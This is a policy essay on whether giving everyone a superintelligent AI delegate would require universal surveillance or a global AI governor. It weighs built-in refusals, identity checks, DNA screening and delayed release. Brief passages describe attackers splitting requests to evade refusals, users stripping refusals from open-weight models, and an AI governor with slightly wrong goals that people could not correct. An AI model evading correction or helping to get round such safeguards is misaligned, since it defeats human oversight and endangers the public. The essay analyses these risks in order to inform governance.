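To enforce its list of prohibitions, a global governor would have to detect preparations for prohibited acts everywhere and defeat any delegate that tried to hide them. States could agree to give it that power, or the company or government that built it could switch it on without their agreement. Either way, it would be able to do far more than enforce the list. An AI that could find every secret laboratory could also find every dissident, and only its goals would keep it from doing so. If those goals were slightly wrong,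 people might be unable to correct them. Even if almost everyone accepted the list, the AI would still have to decide whether a particular vaccine laboratory was violating it.

### The danger of having only one

In a world of many states, one government's failure rarely harms everyone. Bostrom lists several ways a bad state may recover or collapse: better-run rivals overtake it, neighbours intervene, people leave, and foreign successes inspire reform. None of these would work in a bad singleton. Somin adds that the example of the West helped to bring down communism in Eastern Europe. He particularly values the right to emigrate, which nobody could exercise in a world state, because people who move to another country choose their government, while an individual voter almost never decides an election.

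In a 2005 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan explains why a worldwide tyranny might last. He says that totalitarian regimes depend on finding successors who are committed to the system. While freer countries exist, a regime has to expose its future leaders to them or fall dangerously behind, and the exposure tends to demoralize those leaders. A world state would have no free rivals. Caplan therefore sees movement towards world government as the great political danger, and anything that helps solve the succession problem as the great technological danger. A superintelligent enforcer would solve that problem completely, because it wouldn't need a successor.

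AI could also free rulers from depending on their subjects. Bostrom imagines leaders who would kill much of their own population if it helped them keep power. Today, mass killing would provoke revolts and wreck the economy, but an AI police force could suppress the revolts and robots could replace the lost workers. He adds that rulers with such technology would usually have less reason to kill, since they would already be secure and rich.

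In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand more. He warned that exaggerated fears of doom might become the excuse for such a government, so that "unification itself is the greater threat". He also said that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. His estimate includes futures in which no world government ever forms, so the risk would be higher if one were created.

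Somin supposes that a democratic world government has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Over a century, that gives a 63 per cent chance of dictatorship, not the 37 per cent he states, which is the chance that it would stay democratic. A 1 per cent yearly risk of devastation adds up in the same way, so if the two yearly risks were equal, the choice would depend on which outcome was worse.

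The tyranny might well be worse than the devastation, because a world that lost 15 per cent of its people might recover within a few generations, while a tyranny that could detect every conspiracy might never end. The comparison changes if the black ball is a pathogen that could kill nearly everyone, or if devastation itself would bring dictators to power.

Like Zuckerberg, Naam fears concentrated power more than widely shared AI, and says of AI policy that "the very solutions proposed are themselves a risk factor for totalitarianism". A single governor could also fail through an honest mistake. If it approved a technology with a hidden danger, there might be no country left that had rejected it.

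Several safeguards could reduce these risks. Forethought proposes an interim arrangement that members would have to renegotiate after a fixed number of years, as members of the satellite organization Intelsat did. It also proposes fixed voting weights, so that no country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately preserve a range of different societies. But Somin observes that central governments in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power, especially during crises. Safeguards also slow decisions. Requiring five members to agree before the governor acted would make it harder for a would-be tyrant to use its power, but also harder for an official to stop an attack due the next morning.

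### Late 2026

No existing institution comes close to meeting Bostrom's requirement. In late September 2026, six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on AI safety with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

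The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported after a meeting on 3 December that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Like Muse's security agent, they guard against a disobedient AI but not a murderous user. The accord also does not bind the Chinese developers of some of the strongest open-weight models.

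In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI that was due to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, and China's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the term "AI". Both governments promised a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

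Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. An incident channel and a shared rule about weapons could make a Type-2a catastrophe less likely. But neither government has announced any way to inspect the other, and nothing they have announced limits what private citizens may do with a powerful model.

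The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and order developers to withdraw them from the EU market. Since August 2026 it can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Developers that want European customers therefore have good reason to obey. But the Act doesn't cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, and the Commission can't compel other states to adopt the same rules. Withdrawing an open-weight model also wouldn't remove it from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

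Governments could hardly create a governor in time if they waited for a clear danger before starting. Bostrom notes that negotiations can take decades, and that by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. Even the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after chemists first warned that the chemicals it restricts could damage the ozone layer, whereas open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months.

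## Whether surveillance or a global governor is unavoidable

People who want everyone to have a delegate also want to avoid universal surveillance and a global governor. Whether they can avoid both depends on an argument with several steps, and a reasonable person could reject most of them.

### The argument in seven steps

1. Everyone has a loyal superintelligent delegate that is about as capable as anyone else's and that nobody can switch off. A company or government could make this false by giving up any one of those features.
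2. With such a delegate, one person or a small group could carry out some method of mass destruction. This is false if no recipe for ruin exists, or if scarce materials and slow experiments would still defeat an amateur.
3. Enough people would try. This is false if almost nobody wants to kill on that scale, though a single success might be enough if the weapon is a pathogen.
4. Everyone else's delegates could not stop nearly all the attempts or contain the damage. This is probably false for attacks on ordinary software, but it may well be true for pathogens.
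5. Devastation is therefore extremely likely unless something changes. This follows only if the first four claims are very likely to be true together.
6. No narrower measure would prevent devastation reliably enough, in every country, for as long as the danger lasted. Someone who trusts built-in limits, controls on materials or a head start for defenders would deny this.
7. States must therefore watch everyone closely enough to intercept attackers, and a global governor must compel any state that refuses. Someone could accept the other six steps and still reject this one, because they would rather live with the risk than with the cure.

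The conclusion is only about what safety would require. Governments might still fail to build either remedy, or voters might refuse them.

At most, the argument shows that a world with universal delegates can't be safe without surveillance and a governor. A society that found those intolerable could decide not to have universal delegates, but somebody would then have to stop people from running them, which raises the same questions about enforcement.

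### A general ability and a particular threat

Bostrom claims that civilization needs much stronger policing and global governance to have a "general ability to stabilize", meaning an ability to survive whatever black ball comes out of the urn, including those nobody has imagined. He does not claim that every dangerous invention calls for mass surveillance. Some threats may need only a specific defense, as smallpox needs a vaccine.

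Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to begin with partial solutions to particular threats, such as tracking key biological materials and equipment, requiring biotechnology suppliers to check who their customers are, and improving protection for whistleblowers. He warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and may not last. So it would not refute him if screening laboratory supplies stopped one kind of pathogen, and discovering a dangerous pathogen would not prove that surveillance was the only way to stop it.

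Universal delegates make this distinction less reassuring because they would speed up invention. Suppose that someone invents a new way for one person to cause mass destruction every 20 years, and that governments take two years to put a specific fix in place. The world is then vulnerable 10 per cent of the time. If delegates made such inventions ten times as frequent and each fix still took two years, the world would always be vulnerable. If delegates also cut the time for each fix to ten weeks, the share would fall back to about 10 per cent. But many fixes depend on laws, factories and negotiations, which delegates would probably speed up less than research.

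### Doubts about the hypothesis itself

The economist Robin Hanson answered an early version of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He doubted the common belief that technology steadily lets small groups do more damage, and had never seen data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than 200 or 2,000 years earlier, and Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small actors and not found one. Sandberg reckoned that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle are about equal per dollar on a standard index of lethality, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

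This is good evidence that ordinary technical progress has not armed people who act alone. It is less reassuring about superintelligent delegates, because they could do much of a support team's work.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". He argues that reasoning from extreme but unlikely disasters may produce bad policy, because it is very hard to weigh an unlikely catastrophe that favours stronger government against one that favours weaker government, such as a permanent tyranny. He criticises Bostrom for looking harder for unfamiliar advantages of global governance than for unfamiliar disadvantages, and would rather improve the quality of governance first. This is a strong objection to building a High-tech Panopticon because of the hypothesis alone, and Bostrom concedes much of it by leaving open whether the benefits would outweigh the harms overall. The objection would be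 much weaker if researchers showed that a particular weapon was within an amateur's reach, because the disaster would no longer be unlikely.

Nielsen calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. He sees a range of positions between the two hypotheses, and suspects that many disagreements about catastrophic risk result from people holding different positions in that range.

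It may be hard to tell whether one lives in a vulnerable world. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would hardly ever see a fire. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use the oxygen, so a strong spark and a little extra oxygen might set the whole surface alight. Only someone who understood the chemistry would suspect this, and that person would also know how to do it. The example shows that a long safe history is weak evidence that a world is safe, but it is not evidence that Earth has a similar hidden danger.

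*The fragile world hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) extends Bostrom's idea by arguing that a certain kind of complexity makes societies fragile, and that this fragility may be inevitable. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* defines the hypothesis as the claim that continued technological development makes society so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. Such a collapse would not require a black ball or a murderer, so police who watched everyone would have nobody to arrest.

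Surveillance and global governance might even make the world more fragile. If every country depended on one monitoring system, a fault in it could affect them all at once, and so could a fault in a delegate that billions of people used for everything. Bostrom accepts in a note that either remedy could in theory make civilization more vulnerable, for example if leaders with strong surveillance powers were more prone to foolish decisions.

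### What narrower measures would cover

Someone who accepts that universal delegates would be dangerous can still hope a more limited measure would be enough. How much it would help depends on which threats it covers, how long it lasts and who can enforce it.

| Measure | Threats it covers | How long it lasts | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in limits on delegates | Attacks that need a delegate's help | Until an equally capable delegate without limits is available | Developers, perhaps under law |
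| Identity checks | Attackers without credentials, but not insiders | The same | Developers or a licensing body |
| Control of materials | Weapons with scarce or traceable ingredients | Until someone finds a substitute | Suppliers and governments |
| Delayed release | Threats that defenders can prepare for in time | Months, or perhaps a few years | Developers |
| Giving up some technologies | Lines of research already known to be dangerous | Until somebody else takes them up | Funders, scientists and governments |
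| Changing motives | Mainly threats from a few powerful actors | Unknown | Nobody |

None of these measures covers every threat indefinitely, but they fail in different places, which matters if people use several together.

### Limits inside the delegate

A developer can train a delegate to refuse certain requests, as Anthropic does with biological weapons. Such a limit could be broader than any list of banned materials because it could apply to an outcome instead of a method. A superintelligence with a firm rule against helping to kill large numbers of people could recognize such a plan even if it used a weapon nobody had thought of. This measure comes closest, among the narrower ones, to the general ability that Bostrom wants.

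A delegate's refusal to help stops an attacker only while the attacker needs the delegate. If a recipe as simple as Bostrom's hypothetical nuclear weapon made from glass, metal and a battery became public, people could follow it without asking for help. An attacker might also split a plan into requests that each look harmless, and the delegate could connect them only if it remembered the earlier ones.

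In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist affiliated with Harvard and OpenAI, argues for narrow restrictions that address specific, measurable risks and against broad ones based on hypothetical risks. He is particularly afraid of a few people gaining too much power, so he distrusts measures that hand more control to a supposedly good AI, reduce competition between providers or reserve the best models for "the blessed few". In cybersecurity, he would put at least as much effort into giving defenders strong AI as into blocking attackers.

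Barak is less sure of the balance between attack and defence in biology. He expects open models to improve until refusals can no longer keep dangerous advice away from everyone, so he sees refusals as a way to "buy time". He thinks governments should use that time to build physical barriers, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and to detect outbreaks and produce vaccines faster.

Barak also relies on fear of discovery. He imagines a North Korean intelligence officer deciding whether to use an American model for something illegal. If the worst that can happen is a refusal, the officer may as well try, but he will think harder if the company might expose the whole plan. To make this possible without employees reading everyone's conversations, Barak would have AI monitors read them under exact rules about what they may report. Humans would have no access, and there would be strict control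 over how long the data are kept.

This would be surveillance, but much narrower than the High-tech Panopticon, because it would cover only what people did with one dangerous tool. It would deter spies, who have careers and families to lose, better than it would deter the apocalyptic residual. It would also reach only the provider's customers.

Barak's insistence on measurable risks makes sense for a company deciding what to release, since researchers can test whether a model helps beginners. That standard is harder to apply to a weapon that only a superintelligence could devise, because nobody would know what to measure until the weapon existed. Barak is associated with a company that sells access to AI, which is a reason to be cautious about his conclusions, though he is equally worried about AI that only governments and laboratories can use.

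He illustrates that worry with a story in which a terrorist group uses AI in a significant but not catastrophic attack. A panicked American government withholds all new models from the public, so the best AI exists only in laboratories and the national security services. China abandons open models for a secret programme, each side grows afraid of the other, and one of them sees a chance to strike first. In Bostrom's terms, an overreaction to a Type-1 threat creates a Type-2a vulnerability.

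### Checking who is asking

A developer could offer the dangerous capabilities only to people who had proved their identity and need, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. If a million people held credentials for dangerous biology, and one in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, about one of them would be an attacker, compared with 8,200 if everyone had access. If that person made one attempt a year and one attempt in a thousand succeeded, the yearly risk of a successful attack would be 0.1 per cent.

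That estimate assumes attackers are no more likely than anyone else to get credentials, but attackers would have a strong reason to try. If one holder in a thousand sold or lost access, a thousand unvetted people could gain it. If a hundred of those were attackers, the yearly risk would be nearly 10 per cent. Checks also do little to stop insiders such as the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins.

### Controlling materials

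Unlike limits on delegates, controls on materials apply to every attacker, including one whose open-weight delegate will help with anything. The most promising case is DNA synthesis. Companies make DNA to order from a sequence that the customer sends them. Before filling an order, they can compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Bostrom would go further and have a small number of closely monitored providers sell synthesis as a service, so that people could not buy their own machines.

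People who disagree about much else support screening. Barak wants more of it, and so do Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose restricting AI models for this purpose. Screening would mean watching suppliers and some laboratories instead of 8.2 billion people.

Screening has gaps, however. A list of known dangerous sequences would not include a new one designed by an attacker's delegate, though the supplier's own delegate might be able to predict what the new sequence would do. Suppliers would have to share records, because each sees only its own orders. Screening also does nothing about microbes collected from nature or stolen from a laboratory, and it would lose much of its value if good synthesis machines became cheap and common. Bostrom identifies two weaknesses in existing controls on dangerous pathogens. Countries don't coordinate their rules, so attackers can look for the laxest ones, and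 the rules focus on samples although information and technology are increasingly the greater concern.

The scarcity of fissile material helps protect against nuclear weapons, but that protection might not last. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about 50,000 dollars at electricity prices, so a bomb is expensive because of the fissile material, not the energy. If a delegate found an easy way to produce that material from common ingredients, controlling it would be as hopeless as confiscating all the glass in Bostrom's thought experiment.

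### Releasing later, and using the time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner criticizes a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The plan aims to keep dangerous AI from malicious people by tracking advanced chips, guarding the parameters of powerful models and building in safeguards. Toner agrees that AI could soon make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them. But she thinks trying to deny those people access indefinitely would be ineffective and would threaten freedom.

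Toner's reason is that a "frontier target", meaning the most advanced models at any given time, is easier to track than a "fixed-capability target", meaning any model that can do a particular dangerous thing. Governments can keep track of the most advanced models because only a few organizations can afford to train them. But a model that can help a novice make a pandemic virus stays dangerous even after better ones exist, and the cost of matching it keeps falling. Toner says a task that needs one of the world's best computing clusters will often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

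Suppose that training such a model costs a billion dollars at first, which a few companies can afford, and that the cost falls tenfold every year. After three years it costs a million dollars, which thousands of organizations can afford, and after six years it costs a thousand dollars. Inspectors who began with a few data centres would end up searching homes. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone who owned a large plot of land became a suspect because soil contains traces of uranium. A narrow measure that has to last forever can therefore turn into the universal surveillance it was meant to avoid.

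Toner proposes treating the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Companies can lengthen it by holding back open versions of new models, and better forecasts lengthen it by letting people start work before the capability arrives. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models able to help novices create known pathogens.

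Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restricting which AI systems people can get becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They urge societies to also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

Delayed release requires only that a few developers be willing to wait, so it needs no Panopticon or global governor. But the defences must be ready in time, and recent lags of four to seven months are too short to prepare most defences against a pandemic. Toner herself says "I don't particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. Giving billions of people a superintelligence at once would come close to that scenario.

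### Giving up technologies and changing people

Bostrom recommends "differential technological development", which is close to Buterin's d/acc but also involves slowing dangerous technologies. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything possible, because a vaccine is more useful if it comes before a new virus than after it. Bostrom also answers scientists who sometimes excuse dangerous work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. He replies that if their work didn't bring the discovery any closer, it would be a waste of effort.

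Giving everyone an AI delegate would make the kind of restraint the mirror-life researchers showed much harder, unless the delegates refused to continue the work. Bostrom concedes that timing is not a lasting solution if destruction remains easier than protection even once technology is fully mature.

Changing people's motives works better when few people have the power to cause a disaster. Bostrom observes that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rival states felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Persuading a few governments to be more peaceful is difficult, but easier than changing the motives of nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual. Universal delegates would create the harder case by giving everyone the power to cause a disaster.

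Delegates could require several people to approve any dangerous step, which would stop someone acting alone but not a cult like Aum Shinrikyo. A delegate that knew its principal well might talk him out of an attack, unless he had already switched to a delegate that wouldn't try. Nielsen suggests an "AI danger tax". Compulsory insurance or bonds would also make developers pay for the risks they create, but no insurer could compensate the world for a billion deaths.

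### Who writes the limits

Most of these measures depend on built-in limits. Suppose that every delegate refuses to help with mass killing. If users can remove the refusal, the people it is meant to stop will remove it. To prevent this, somebody has to make sure that the refusal can't be removed from any sufficiently capable delegate in the world, including open-weight models that people run at home.

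Limits on personal superintelligence that work everywhere and for everyone would require some body to control developers, chips or private computers in every country, including countries that objected. That body would also have to decide which requests count as helping with mass killing. With those powers it would be a global governor, so such limits would not be an alternative to having one.

Refusals might not bind the governor itself either. Barak expects strong pressure to use models with fewer refusals in classified work, since armies need systems that follow predictable rules. A general's delegate would then plan an attack that citizens' delegates would refuse to plan, so Type-2a vulnerabilities would be unchanged.

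One reply is that a governor that enforces a few prohibitions is very different from a ruler. Nearly everyone already accepts that private citizens may not own nuclear weapons, without feeling that this rule governs their lives. A ruler is frightening because of the power to add new rules. A limit on mass killing could be fixed in advance, and because it would ban an outcome rather than particular weapons, nobody would have to amend it each time someone invented a new one.

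This reply is sound but incomplete. If nobody can change the rule, nobody can correct its mistakes, but anyone who can change it might extend it to protests or forbidden books. Delegates would also have to decide whether the rule applied to a government planning its nuclear deterrent.

Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, offers a way to judge how drastic such a rule would be. They regard an intervention as more "extraordinary" the more it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not responsible for them, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. A compulsory limit on every delegate would do the first two. It would not have to bypass ordinary lawmaking if elected parliaments passed it, though a superpower that imposed it on other countries would bypass their parliaments.

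They also warn that restrictions tend to grow. They say governments would have to restrict open-weight models to keep dangerous AI away from attackers, and then perhaps license every release. In the 1990s the American government tried to control encryption software and even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and policy changes undid most of the restrictions, and encryption later became the basis of online banking. This is a useful warning about officials' judgement, though strong encryption never gave one person the means to kill millions.

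Another reply is that competing providers could all enforce the same prohibitions without anyone ruling them. Many colour copiers will not copy banknotes, for example, and Adobe includes software from a group of central banks in Photoshop so that it won't open high-quality images of banknotes. The companies do this voluntarily, and nobody thinks of central banks as a world government. If several companies supplied delegates, users who disliked one company's politics could switch to another, and no single company could add a prohibition for the whole world.

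Skilled counterfeiters get round the copiers, but they do little harm because a currency can survive some forged notes. With a sufficiently deadly pathogen, one provider with weak safeguards might be enough to allow a catastrophe. Competition would also push providers to relax their rules where an attack is hardest to distinguish from research, because biologists want fewer mistaken refusals. Providers do not enforce a common standard now. For example, Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of the offensive cyber tasks in the American and British tests.

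Providers that did hold it could punish one that didn't, for example by persuading chip makers not to supply it. Together they would then act as a governor, but no single member would control it, which would be a considerable safeguard. The governments of the United States and China have the most influence over leading developers. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, members of an unofficial dialogue between the two countries discuss whether their governments could work together against misuse by people outside government.

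The limits would also matter less if there were other protections. Suppose that refusals, identity checks and controls on materials each independently stopped 90 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Together they would stop 99.9 per cent, reducing eight catastrophes a year to a yearly risk of about 0.8 per cent. But an attacker with an unrestricted open-weight delegate would escape both refusals and identity checks. If every attacker had one, only the controls on materials would remain, and the yearly risk would be about 56 per cent.

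Controls on materials might still be strict enough to work alone against a pathogen that requires synthetic DNA, if few companies made DNA synthesizers and their governments agreed on the rules. Such controls would be useless against a weapon made from household materials. If one person could use such a weapon to kill millions, none of the narrower measures would be reliable once the recipe was public, and Bostrom's case for watching everyone would be strongest.

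Governments could also end up imposing surveillance or heavy restrictions because they neglected the alternatives. Kapoor and Narayanan think that policymakers must invest heavily in resilience or be forced into more drastic and less effective measures later. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which they say the American government is bad at, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with a single order. After an attack, a government that had not built these slower protections might have time only for drastic measures.
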